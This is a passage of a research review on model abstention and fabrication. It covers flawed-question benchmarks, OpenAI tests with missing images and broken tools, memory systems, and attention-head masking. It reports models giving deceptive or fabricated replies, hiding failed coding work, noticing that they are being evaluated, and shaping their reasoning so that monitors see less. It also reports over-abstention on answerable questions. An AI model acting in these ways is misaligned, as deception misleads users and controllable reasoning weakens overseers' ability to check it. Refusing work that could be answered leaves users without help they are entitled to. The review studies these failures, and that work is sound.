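A missing fact is only one reason to abstain. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, start with questions that leading models answer correctly and then damage the question or its context in one of six ways:

- The question becomes ambiguous.
- The context contradicts itself.
- A necessary fact is missing.
- The question assumes something false, such as the existence of a company's "Mars division".
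- The context has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
- The question asks for an opinion that facts cannot settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

One question originally asked when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version shortens the name to "the company", and the context now also mentions the Dutch East India Company.

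The researchers had 176 recipes for such changes, at three levels of severity. A mild flaw should not stop a competent model from answering, but a medium or severe one should make it abstain. Four language models made the changes and checked one another's work, and the researchers kept a case only if all four models approved it. An expert reviewed 180 cases from each of the two tests and accepted 93% of the single-document cases and 88% of the multi-document ones.

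A model scored on a flawed question only if it abstained and chose the right reason from the list. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one document, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 did best with several documents, at 47.4%.

These scores combine two abilities, noticing that something is wrong and identifying what it is. GPT-4o was good at noticing, answering only 4.3% of the single-document questions on which it should have abstained, but when it abstained, it named the right reason about 54% of the time. It also abstained on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all contained a mild flaw, so the rate may not apply to ordinary questions, but it suggests that part of GPT-4o's success at noticing flaws came from abstaining on almost anything unusual.

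When models gave the wrong reason, it was usually missing information. On average, they gave this reason in 82% of the single-document cases where the real flaw was the level of detail. The mistake may not matter much to a user who only wants to avoid false answers, but it does matter if the reason determines what happens next. A reply that information is missing sends the user looking for another document, which will not help if the question was ambiguous.

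When a fact really was missing, the models answered anyway in 12% of cases on average with one document and in 57% with several. The gap is large, although some of those answers may have been legitimate, because a fact removed from one document can survive in another and the checks were not perfect. The researchers also found that an unrelated passage sometimes misled a model about what the question meant. In one case, a passage about charging fouls in sport interfered with a question about credit charges.

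Letting Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its score on this test by less than a point. Lewis found that reasoning had much larger effects, for better and for worse, on questions about nonexistent leases. The two tests differ in models, document lengths and scoring, so comparing them does not show whether reasoning helps more with a missing record than with a subtle flaw.

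### True statements about something else

Every statement in the Dallas passage is true, but its figures are for the wrong year, and a model that overlooks the year will use them. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and compared it with the effect of a plainly false passage.

The researchers wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for insufficient information. One kind of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a particular date, such as California's on January 1, 2015. The "out-of-scope" passage gives the true figure for another date, such as a year later. The false passage gives that same figure for the date in the question. Both passages therefore point to the same wrong option, which the researchers call the lure. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and looked at the questions that each model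 had answered correctly without any passage.

| Passage shown | Chose the lure |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 29.3% |
| False only | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 0.9% |
| False and correct | 21.0% |

When given only the out-of-scope passage, the models kept their right answer 56.8% of the time and abstained 12.2% of the time. Either response is defensible, depending on whether the user wants the model to draw on its training. Choosing the lure is not defensible, because the passage does not support it for the date in the question. OLMo 2 13B chose the lure 73% of the time, which raises the average considerably, while the other five models averaged 21%.

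Passages about a different person or thing with the same name misled models most often. Models answered with the lure in 74% of these cases, compared with 8% for one group of questions in which only the location differed. The Baratheon records were harmless, but in that experiment the right record was also in the context. In *MisleadQA*, too, adding a correct passage nearly eliminated the out-of-scope errors.

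A correct passage did not reliably cancel a false one. The models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first. A search engine that ranks a wrong passage at the top could therefore mislead a model even if the right one follows. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that when three small models received only a false passage, 59.6% of the answers they gave repeated the planted falsehood.

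Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognized 62% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable, even though each one stated its date, place or subject. They chose the lure 66% of the time when they had judged the passage applicable, and 20% of the time when they had correctly rejected it. Failing to notice the mismatch explains many of the errors, but not all. Because the models judged and answered in separate requests, a model that spotted the mismatch in one may have overlooked it in the other.

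The researchers then told the models to answer only from passages that apply and otherwise to abstain. With the out-of-scope passage alone, abstention rose from 12% to 78% and the share of lures fell from 29% to 15%. Correct answers fell from 57% to 7%, as intended, because the instruction barred the models from using their own knowledge. But when the correct passage was the only one, the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%, even though the context fully supported the answers.

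### Unrelated text can make a model abstain too much

Irrelevant text can do a great deal of harm when the model is supposed to answer from memory, although it did little in the secret-code experiment, where the answer was in the context. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 500 trivia questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The researchers then repeated the questions with an unrelated English Wikipedia paragraph before each one.

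| Abstention rate | Question alone | After an unrelated paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.2% | 42.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.2% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.2% | 99.8% |

Four of the five models abstained on more than half of the questions. Marwah and colleagues think the models treated the paragraph as the text of a reading test and abstained because it did not contain the answer. This seems likely. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, the same paragraph lowered the accuracy of four of the models by at most about five points, so they probably still had access to what they knew.

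The researchers used the same paragraph throughout, so a different one might have a weaker effect. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Instructing a model to ignore the extra text did not always prevent the problem. A single Hindi sentence with an instruction to ignore that sentence as irrelevant raised Qwen's abstention rate from 35% to 73%, but left Llama 3.1 8B's at about 6%.

Joren and colleagues found the reverse, that passages made models abstain less. The studies used different models, but also different passages. A retrieved passage about the right topic often contains a name or date of the kind the question asks for, and a random paragraph rarely does, so the retrieved passage gives the model something to answer with. If this explanation is right, replacing a random paragraph with ones increasingly close to the question's topic should turn abstentions into wrong answers.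 Testing this would require only the same trivia questions.

Whether the extra abstention does harm depends on what the model would have answered. Without the paragraph, Mistral 7B answered about 74% of the trivia questions wrongly and 16% correctly, so most of the answers it withheld were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 52% correctly without the paragraph. With it, the model attempted only 19% of the questions, so it lost correct answers on at least a third of all the questions.

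## Assistants given a missing image, a missing file or a broken tool

A model has nothing to search when a user asks about a chart but forgets to attach it, when an upload fails, or when a browsing tool returns an error instead of a page. It only has to detect that the input is missing and report it. Some widely used assistants have failed at this most of the time, although it should be easier than establishing that a lease is missing from 637 documents.

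### Chart questions without the charts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed every image and kept the questions. It classed 87% of the replies from o3, its previous leading reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

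OpenAI ran similar tests with a broken browsing tool and with coding tasks that the model could not complete, for example because it had no network access.

| What was wrong | o3, deceptive replies | GPT-5, deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task blocked | 47% | 17% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from training on tasks a lot like the tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. To create these tasks, OpenAI disabled tools, made them return error codes, and deleted important content from users' requests.

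GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable. It abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This may be partly because a missing image is much easier to notice than something like a false assumption in a question. But the result suggests that a model can learn to report a missing attachment without becoming much better at recognizing other questions it cannot answer.

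### "Only output an integer"

The missing-image problem reappeared four months later in GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the test on that model and separates prompts that demand a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

| Failure rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
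| Browsing tool returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.1's rate of 34% does not necessarily mean it did worse than GPT-5, whose rate was 9%. The first card counts replies classed as deceptive, while the second describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, which makes it easier for a reply to count as a failure. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both results come from the same card.

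OpenAI's partial explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of abstaining when the two conflicted. This fits the 35-point gap between strict and lenient prompts. It can't be the whole explanation, because even with lenient prompts GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 20 points more often than GPT-5.1. The prompt format hardly affected GPT-5.1.

A model told to output only an integer cannot report that the image is missing without breaking that instruction. Someone who asks about a single chart may realize that they forgot to attach it, but a program that sends thousands of charts to a model and stores the results will record an invented "7" as a measurement. Developers could allow a special value for missing input, such as "null", so that the model can answer honestly in the required format. But GPT-5.2 often answered even under lenient instructions, so this might not solve the problem.

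The coding tests included a form of missing file. In some tasks, the instructions did not match the codebase provided, and GPT-5.2 tended to write an entire codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a good-faith attempt and did not falsely claim success. Whether it is benign surely depends on what the model tells the user. If the model says in its final message that the expected code was missing and that it wrote a replacement, the user can discard the replacement. Otherwise, the user may think the original code now works.

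The last row of the table comes from an automated monitor that OpenAI ran on large samples of conversations with users before release. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was much more honest than GPT-5.1, even though it did far worse with missing images. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so an average over all conversations can improve while a model gets worse at handling them.

Overall scores can hide such a weakness in medical advice too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 met 96.6% on health criteria validated by physicians, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when information might be missing.

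### When the search tool is unavailable

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 77.8% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about seven times that of GPT-5, which failed 11% of the time with a broken browser, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the newer test counts silence about the tool as a failure. A model that answers correctly from memory without mentioning the search problem would fail. Such an answer is not a fabrication, though the user would still want to know that the model had not looked anything up. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its products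 use to discourage deceptive behaviour, so the rate in those products may be lower.

The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. In the card's main text, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is 10 times Astra's. After OpenAI updated the test later in September 2026, the ratio was almost 50. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, failed about a sixteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper still, failed about a third as often as its predecessor.

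Giving Astra more time made little difference. OpenAI set simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to one year, and the failure rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%.

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from the safety research organization Apollo Research, found that GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. Within each test environment, however, these samples were not consistently more or less deceptive than the others. Apollo later tested Astra and found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

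Apollo's elaborate scenarios involved strategic deception and sabotage. A broken search tool is an everyday fault, so it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Astra's result with the broken search tool is therefore probably more informative than its results in Apollo's scenarios, but it covers only one kind of failure.

Some evidence suggests that the improvement did not extend to every kind of task in the next release. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the report's headline does not name the model used for comparison. This evidence is weak and second-hand, and it concerns coding rather than missing input.

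Anthropic also monitors this kind of error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "input hallucination" and disclaiming tool results among the problems Anthropic's automated audit checks for. The model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty, but that ranking does not show how often it would describe an image that never arrived, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's percentages.

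### Notes about somebody else

An assistant with a memory can face a subtler version of the problem, in which it receives information about the wrong person. A memory system condenses past conversations into notes, stores them, and gives the model the ones that seem relevant in later conversations. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses five sets of tests to find where such systems go wrong.

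One set, Persona-Retrieval, contains 100 short profiles of invented people, with three questions about each. In one profile, Yuki Tanaka refuses to eat shellfish because of a severe allergic reaction. A direct question asks what food to avoid serving to Tanaka. A misleading one asks whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, and the correct reply is "I don't have information about Noah Brooks." Just over half of the 300 questions are misleading.

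The recommended reply, like "I could not find it", would be true even if someone had told the assistant about Noah and the memory system had lost the fact.

Many memory systems search in a way that can return a note about the wrong person. Three of the four systems in the study return a fixed number of stored notes, choosing those closest in meaning to the question. A question about Noah and shellfish is close to a note about Yuki and shellfish, so the search can return that note even if the memory contains nothing about Noah. If the note includes Yuki's name, the model can notice the mismatch and decline to answer. But if the system has shortened the note to "allergic to shellfish", the model can't tell that it is about someone else.

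A model that then replies that Noah cannot eat shellfish has not fabricated anything in the sense used here, because its context appears to support the answer. The error happened earlier, when the system wrote the note. Garg and colleagues therefore use a second model to examine what the system stored and retrieved, and to assign each failure to storage, summarization, retrieval or the answering model's reasoning. If the system stored a fact but attached it to the wrong person, the second model still counts the fact as stored and classifies the error as a summarization failure.

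Reasoning errors were infrequent across the tests. Retrieving more notes or using a stronger language model within the memory system helped little, and in several cases made the results worse. This suggests that training the answering model to abstain would fix only part of the problem, since the model also has to receive notes that identify the person they are about.

### Fabrication or deception

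OpenAI reports the missing-image and broken-tool results under the heading of deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In the same section, it writes that earlier models would "hallucinate" answers about missing images. "Deception" and "hallucinate" suggest different faults, and the difference matters when deciding how to correct the behavior.

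The definition requires a mismatch between what the model says and the information it has, but not an intention to mislead. When a browsing tool returns an error, the mismatch is easy to establish because the error is in the model's context. If the model then claims to report what a website says, it misrepresents what happened, whatever caused it to write that reply. A missing image may leave no error message. A model that answers "7" to a question about the image has fabricated an answer, but only its reasoning could show whether it also concealed that the image was missing.

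Developers can read the steps that a reasoning model writes before it replies. If the model notes in those steps that there is no image and then settles on 7 as a likely number, replying "7" with no warning would conceal a gap it had already identified. If it instead describes a chart as though one were there, the fabrication began in the reasoning, and the reply matches it. Neither of the two cards with missing-image results reports how many replies were of each kind, so it is safer to treat 87% and 88.8% as rates of fabrication than as rates of deception in OpenAI's sense.

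There is better evidence of concealment in ordinary conversations. OpenAI used an automated monitor to compare the written reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 with their behaviour in a large sample representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a check on conversations that OpenAI had labelled, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could be lower in real use if deception is rarer there than in the labelled set.

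Some of the flagged behaviour is minor. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, leaving out citations that its instructions required, and in many of these cases it had no relevant sources to cite.

OpenAI thinks that models may pick up deception from their training data or learn it later, when graders that can't detect a bluff reward confident answers. Some o3 users described its behaviour more harshly. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes Peter Wildeford, who counted three occasions in about ten hours of use when o3 invented clearly false facts, including one in an email it was drafting for him. He called o3 the first model whose misalignment he could feel, meaning that it seemed to pursue something other than what he wanted.

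Many such cases have a simpler explanation. If a weather tool fails, a model that has learned to produce likely text will tend to write something that looks like a weather report, because such reports usually follow requests for the weather. This can happen without any aim to mislead. That tendency is enough to explain the false fact in Wildeford's email, and probably many answers about missing charts.

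That explanation is less satisfying when a model correctly writes in its reasoning that a tool failed, then tells the user that it worked. "Deception" is a fair description of that behaviour, even if nobody knows what caused it.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it failed to notice a missing image or noticed and answered anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning and much better at controlling what it wrote there. In one comparison, where the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to identify an official by a nickname without reasoning about the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still gave the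 right answer. If a model can do this, reasoning that never mentions a missing image is weak evidence that the model failed to notice.

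## Switching off the attention heads that copy from the context

When a user forgets to attach an image, the answer is missing from the context. Researchers can also leave the answer in the context and disable the attention heads that the model uses to retrieve it. They then know that the answer is there but the model has not retrieved it, which is hard to establish when a model gets a question about a long document wrong.

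Wu and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2024. They called the heads that copy requested words from the context into the output "retrieval heads", and reported that a model without them hallucinates. But the experiments so far don't establish that a model with damaged retrieval will make something up instead of saying that it found nothing.

### How to score a head

Wu and colleagues gave models the needle-in-a-haystack test and recorded where every head was attending as the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a token if, as the model writes it, the head gives the most weight to that same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is the number of needle tokens it copies in this way, divided by the number of tokens in the needle.

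Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", and count each of the ten words as one token. When the model writes "sandwich", a head gets credit if it attends most strongly to "sandwich" in the needle, but not if it attends most strongly to "Dolores". A head that gets credit only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 2/10, or 0.2.

The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, which is roughly 30 to 60 in a model with 1,024 heads. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero.

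A head can average 0.1 by copying one word in ten in every test, or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests and nothing in the rest. The researchers therefore also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts.

Further training hardly changes which heads copy from the context. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between base models and their descendants, including chat versions, but below 0.1 between unrelated model families. Developers usually teach a model to decline questions during this later training. If a base model and its chat version respond differently to a failed search, the retrieval heads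 are therefore probably not the cause.

### What happened when the researchers masked them

Wu and colleagues tested whether models need these heads by masking them, which removes their contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. They used new needles and masked the highest-scoring heads first. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less harm, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop.

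The answers got worse in stages. After the researchers masked the heads with scores above 0.4, models began to leave out parts of the needle. A model might mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park, because the weaker heads were still copying fragments. As the researchers masked more heads, models invented answers more often. In one example, the model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, and in another, Llama 2 7B recommended going to the beach. Both answers are fluent and sensible, but nothing in the text supports them.

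Models sometimes invented answers even with all their heads intact. In these cases, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so they must be assigned to some token even when nothing matches. The first token usually carries little useful information, so attending to it is fairly harmless.

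In another kind of error, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong section, and the model copied irrelevant text from the haystack. So finding nothing and finding the wrong passage differ inside the model, which Roig's lease questions could not show.

Retrieval heads also matter outside the needle test. The researchers asked Mistral 7B Instruct questions about recent news articles, which it could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. When the model answered exam questions and arithmetic problems directly, masking retrieval heads made little difference, but it hurt performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A model that reasons in steps has to keep referring to the question and to what it has already written, so the benefit that some models get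 from reasoning before they answer may depend on these heads.

### Later experiments

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the experiment with a needle that no model could guess, a passphrase of five random characters. OLMo-2 7B recalled the passphrase every time in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, but never after Bayram masked 87 retrieval heads. Masking 58 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 7B reduced its recall from 1.0 to 0.58. Masking the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect in either model.

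Bayram probably left some of Qwen's retrieval heads running, which may be why the model kept some of its recall. The study used a quicker detection method than the original, based on where each head attends just before the answer. When Bayram tried a stricter method on Qwen, the two sets of heads overlapped by only 22%.

Bayram also tested partial damage to the heads. Many models track word order by rotating parts of each key, and of the list they compare it with, at different speeds. The slowest parts are the most useful over long distances. Removing the slowest 16 of 128 dimensions from OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.885, and removing 32 lowered it to 0.175. Removing 32 random dimensions left it at 0.98. The 16-dimension cut barely affected how well OLMo predicted ordinary text, so a model can start to lose facts from its context while writing about as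 fluently as before. The same cut reduced Qwen's text prediction more.

A fixed list of retrieval heads describes only average behavior. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* tracks which heads copy as each token is generated. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 at a time but 238 different ones overall. The researchers had the model predict its next token, masked the heads that were copying from the needle, and had it predict again. Masking 20 heads this way reduced accuracy on 5,000-token texts from 1.0 to 0.0. Other heads began copying in their place but could not make up for the loss.

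Masking the same number of heads from a fixed list did less damage. Some of this difference follows from the design, because the procedure finds and masks the heads that are about to copy the right token. That should do more harm than masking any list of heads chosen in advance.

Attention heads can also use a passage without copying from it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a text that connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. If a question calls for the person's name, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and pass on information that makes "Yuki" a more likely answer. The original retrieval score does not count this contribution, because the text the head attends to differs from the answer.

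Their method measures what a head contributes as well as where it attends. For each token, it multiplies the head's attention weight by how much the information from that token raises the model's score for the correct answer. It then adds up these contributions across the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text.

They tested six models on questions that share few or no words with the needle. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the 50 heads their method ranked highest cut the score from 0.401 to 0.000. The score measures overlap with the expected wording, so zero means the replies shared no words with the correct answers. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest original retrieval scores cut the score to 0.292. The model still did about as well as before on simple sums and on questions such as which country Paris is in.

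The method picks heads that push the model towards the right answer, so disabling them might lower the score for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers disabled heads that also pushed strongly towards the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. The score stayed near its normal level, which suggests that it depends on heads reading the needle.

### Using a damaged model to correct an intact one

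Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, found a practical use for masking. They run a model on the same input twice, once intact and once with its strongest retrieval heads masked. If the masked version strongly favours a word, that word probably does not depend on the context. DeCoRe therefore lowers its score:

score = (1 + α) · log(intact probability) − α · log(masked probability)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. In the main version, α equals the entropy of the intact model's prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible next tokens. The correction is therefore stronger when the prediction is less certain.

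Suppose the intact model gives a 45% probability to the name in the document and 55% to a more famous name, while the masked version gives them 10% and 90%. The entropy of the intact prediction is about 0.69. The correction raises the probability of the name in the document to 76%, so the model now answers with that name instead of the more famous one.

The researchers tested this on NQ-Swap, a dataset in which a substitute replaces the real answer in each passage. To succeed, a model has to answer from the passage instead of from what it learned in training.

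| Llama 3 8B Instruct on NQ-Swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 60.6% |
| Ten random heads masked | 61.4% |
| Ten retrieval heads masked | 42.9% |
| DeCoRe | 66.1% |

DeCoRe raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.7% on ordinary questions with a supporting passage. A simpler method, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, reached 74.2% on NQ-Swap. But that method needs a separate passage to remove, while DeCoRe also works when the relevant material is part of the instructions.

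DeCoRe could make a model less likely to abstain even when the answer is absent, because its formula penalizes words to which the masked version assigns high probability. If masking made a reply more likely to begin with "I could not find", DeCoRe would make that opening less likely in the final output.

The results only hint at whether this happens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, DeCoRe lowered the rate of "I have no comment" replies from 43.9% to 38.7% for the 8B model but raised it from 53.1% to 56.8% for the 70B model. The questions come without a document, so neither change is strong evidence of what a model does after a failed search.

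### Finding the right passage and then losing it

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, started from fabricated replies instead of damaged models. They used a dataset in which people had marked fabrications in answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied documents. For each attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat, they measured how close in meaning each generated token was to the context tokens the head attended to. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the match was weaker on average in fabricated replies than in truthful ones.

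The heads most closely linked to fabrication tended to be "copying heads", which the researchers identified from the model's internal weights. The link was moderate, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. Copying heads resemble retrieval heads but are not necessarily the same ones, since Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads by their behaviour in needle tests.

Sun and colleagues also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction of the next token, as a rough measure of how much stored knowledge the layer added. Later layers changed the prediction more when the reply was fabricated. To test for cause and effect, they added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful replies more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

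Copying heads sometimes missed the relevant material. More often, according to Sun and colleagues, they attended to it and the model lost the information later. In the needle tests, by contrast, the retrieval heads of a fabricating model mostly attended to the first token. The tasks may explain the difference, since a needle is one sentence in a long, unrelated text, while most of a news article is relevant to its summary.

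If the attention heads find nothing in the context, the model could in principle detect that and abstain. But if they find the right passage and stored knowledge then overrides it, there may be no failed search to detect. It would also be false for the model to say "not found", because it had retrieved the passage it needed.

The two measures together can help detect fabrication. On the same collection, they gave an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.82 for the 13B version. AUROC is the chance that a fabricated reply scores higher than a truthful one. The best competing method for the 7B model reached 0.73, so the advantage was small. The researchers also tried strengthening the copying heads and weakening the later feed-forward layers whenever the score was high. According to GPT-4o's comparison of the replies, this reduced fabrication somewhat.

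### Does damage lead to fabrication or abstention?

The masking experiments show clearly that models lose access to the answer. They say much less about what the models write in its place.

| Study | Models | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned | Recall of the needle |
| Bayram | Probably base | Exact passphrase |
| *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* | Instruction-tuned | Exact magic word |
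| Non-literal retrieval, by Gema and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Overlap with the expected wording |
| DeCoRe, by Gema and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Correct answer appears in the reply |
| Sun and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Truthful or fabricated |

None of these measures separates an abstention from an invented answer. The first five count both as failures, and the last has no category for abstention. Even the drop to 0.000 in Qwen3 8B could mean either that the model named the wrong person every time or that it always replied that the answer was not in the text.

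The wording of the prompt matters too, since a model is more likely to abstain if its instructions allow it. Wu and colleagues do not print their prompt. Bayram simply asked, "What is the secret passphrase?" The prompt in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* asks for a short, direct reply and tells the model not to give information from outside the document. It neither offers "not found" as an option nor forbids it, although a model that followed the instruction strictly would not invent a magic word.

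The San Francisco answers are the clearest evidence of fabrication, but they are weak evidence about chat assistants. The model that recommended the beach had extra training on long texts but none in following instructions. Such a model tends to make a suggestion because suggestions usually follow questions about what to do in a city. The question also has good answers outside the document, so an assistant given no document could reasonably recommend the Golden Gate Bridge. A random passphrase would be a better test, because a model that cannot retrieve it has to invent one or abstain, but the passphrase experiment scored both as zero.

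Wu and colleagues read the failed replies and list incomplete answers, made-up answers and text copied from the wrong place, but no replies that said the answer could not be found. Since they switched off heads in instruction-tuned models as well as base models, this is some evidence that such replies were rare. They do not report how often each kind of error occurred or break the errors down by model.

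Masking may also lead a model to fabricate by removing the signal that a search failed, as well as the ability to search. When an intact head attends mainly to the first token, it still passes something on to later layers, which may help the model detect that nothing matched. A head whose output researchers have set to zero passes on nothing, which never happened in training. The study of non-literal retrieval used a less disruptive method, which makes a head attend to the text without regard to its content. This may be closer to a natural failure, but the study's scoring still doesn't show whether the model abstained.

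Roig found that intact models differ widely in how often they fabricate an answer when a fact is absent. If a model responds in much the same way when it fails to retrieve an answer that is present, models with masked heads should differ widely too, which is another reason to doubt a general rule.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would start with an instruction-tuned model that usually abstains when a fact is missing. Researchers would hide a random code in half of a set of long documents, then ask the model for the code in every document, with explicit permission to reply "not found". They would run every question with the model intact, with its retrieval heads masked, and with the same number of randomly chosen heads masked. They would then sort the replies into correct codes, partial codes, other values from the text, invented codes and abstentions.

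The most useful comparison is between the masked model when the code is present and the intact model when the code is absent, because neither can retrieve a code. The abstention rates below are made up to illustrate three possible results.

| What masking does | Intact, code absent | Masked, code present | Masked, code absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hides the code | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Also stops the model noticing that it found nothing | 95% | 10% | 10% |
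| Lets fragments through, which the model completes | 95% | 40% | 95% |

The second pattern would mean that the damage causes fabrication, but only because it also impairs the model's ability to abstain. The third would fit the original experiment, in which the model gave incomplete answers before it began making them up. Masking a few heads at a time would help tell these explanations apart, since fragments should disappear as the damage increases. The researchers would also need some questions that the model can answer from memory, in case masking simply makes it decline everything.

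None of the papers discussed here makes this comparison. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* comes closest, because it tested instruction-tuned models on random strings they could not have already known. Sorting the failed replies into abstentions and invented strings would show what the models do when the answer is in the prompt but they fail to retrieve it. The comparison would also require running the same prompts without the magic word, so that the answer is absent.

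## Compressing or deleting the model's record of the context

To save memory in ordinary use, people who run language models discard or compress parts of the key-value cache. This can cause damage similar to masking attention heads, which only researchers do. The heads still work, but some of the information they would have used is gone.

### Why operators shrink the cache

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads, which are sets of keys and values that groups of attention heads share. For each token, every key-value head stores one key and one value, each a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up about 131,000 bytes. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 16.8 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's parameters, which need about 16. Users can share one copy of the parameters, but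 each user's document needs its own cache.

Operators can store each number in the record with fewer bits (quantization) or delete the entries that a scoring rule rates as least important (eviction). They can also train a small set of new keys and values to replace those of the whole document (learned compression).

Eviction can work because attention carries information forward, so a later cache entry may preserve what a deleted one held. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed 75% of Qwen3 8B's cache, and its score on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, fell only from 93.9 to 90.1. But they warn that isolated facts such as passwords may exist only in their original entries. The rent in a lease is often an isolated fact too.

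If eviction removes the only entries that record the rent, the model can no longer reach the answer, even though it is still in the user's document. Recovering those entries would require processing the document again.

### Fabrication near 90% compression

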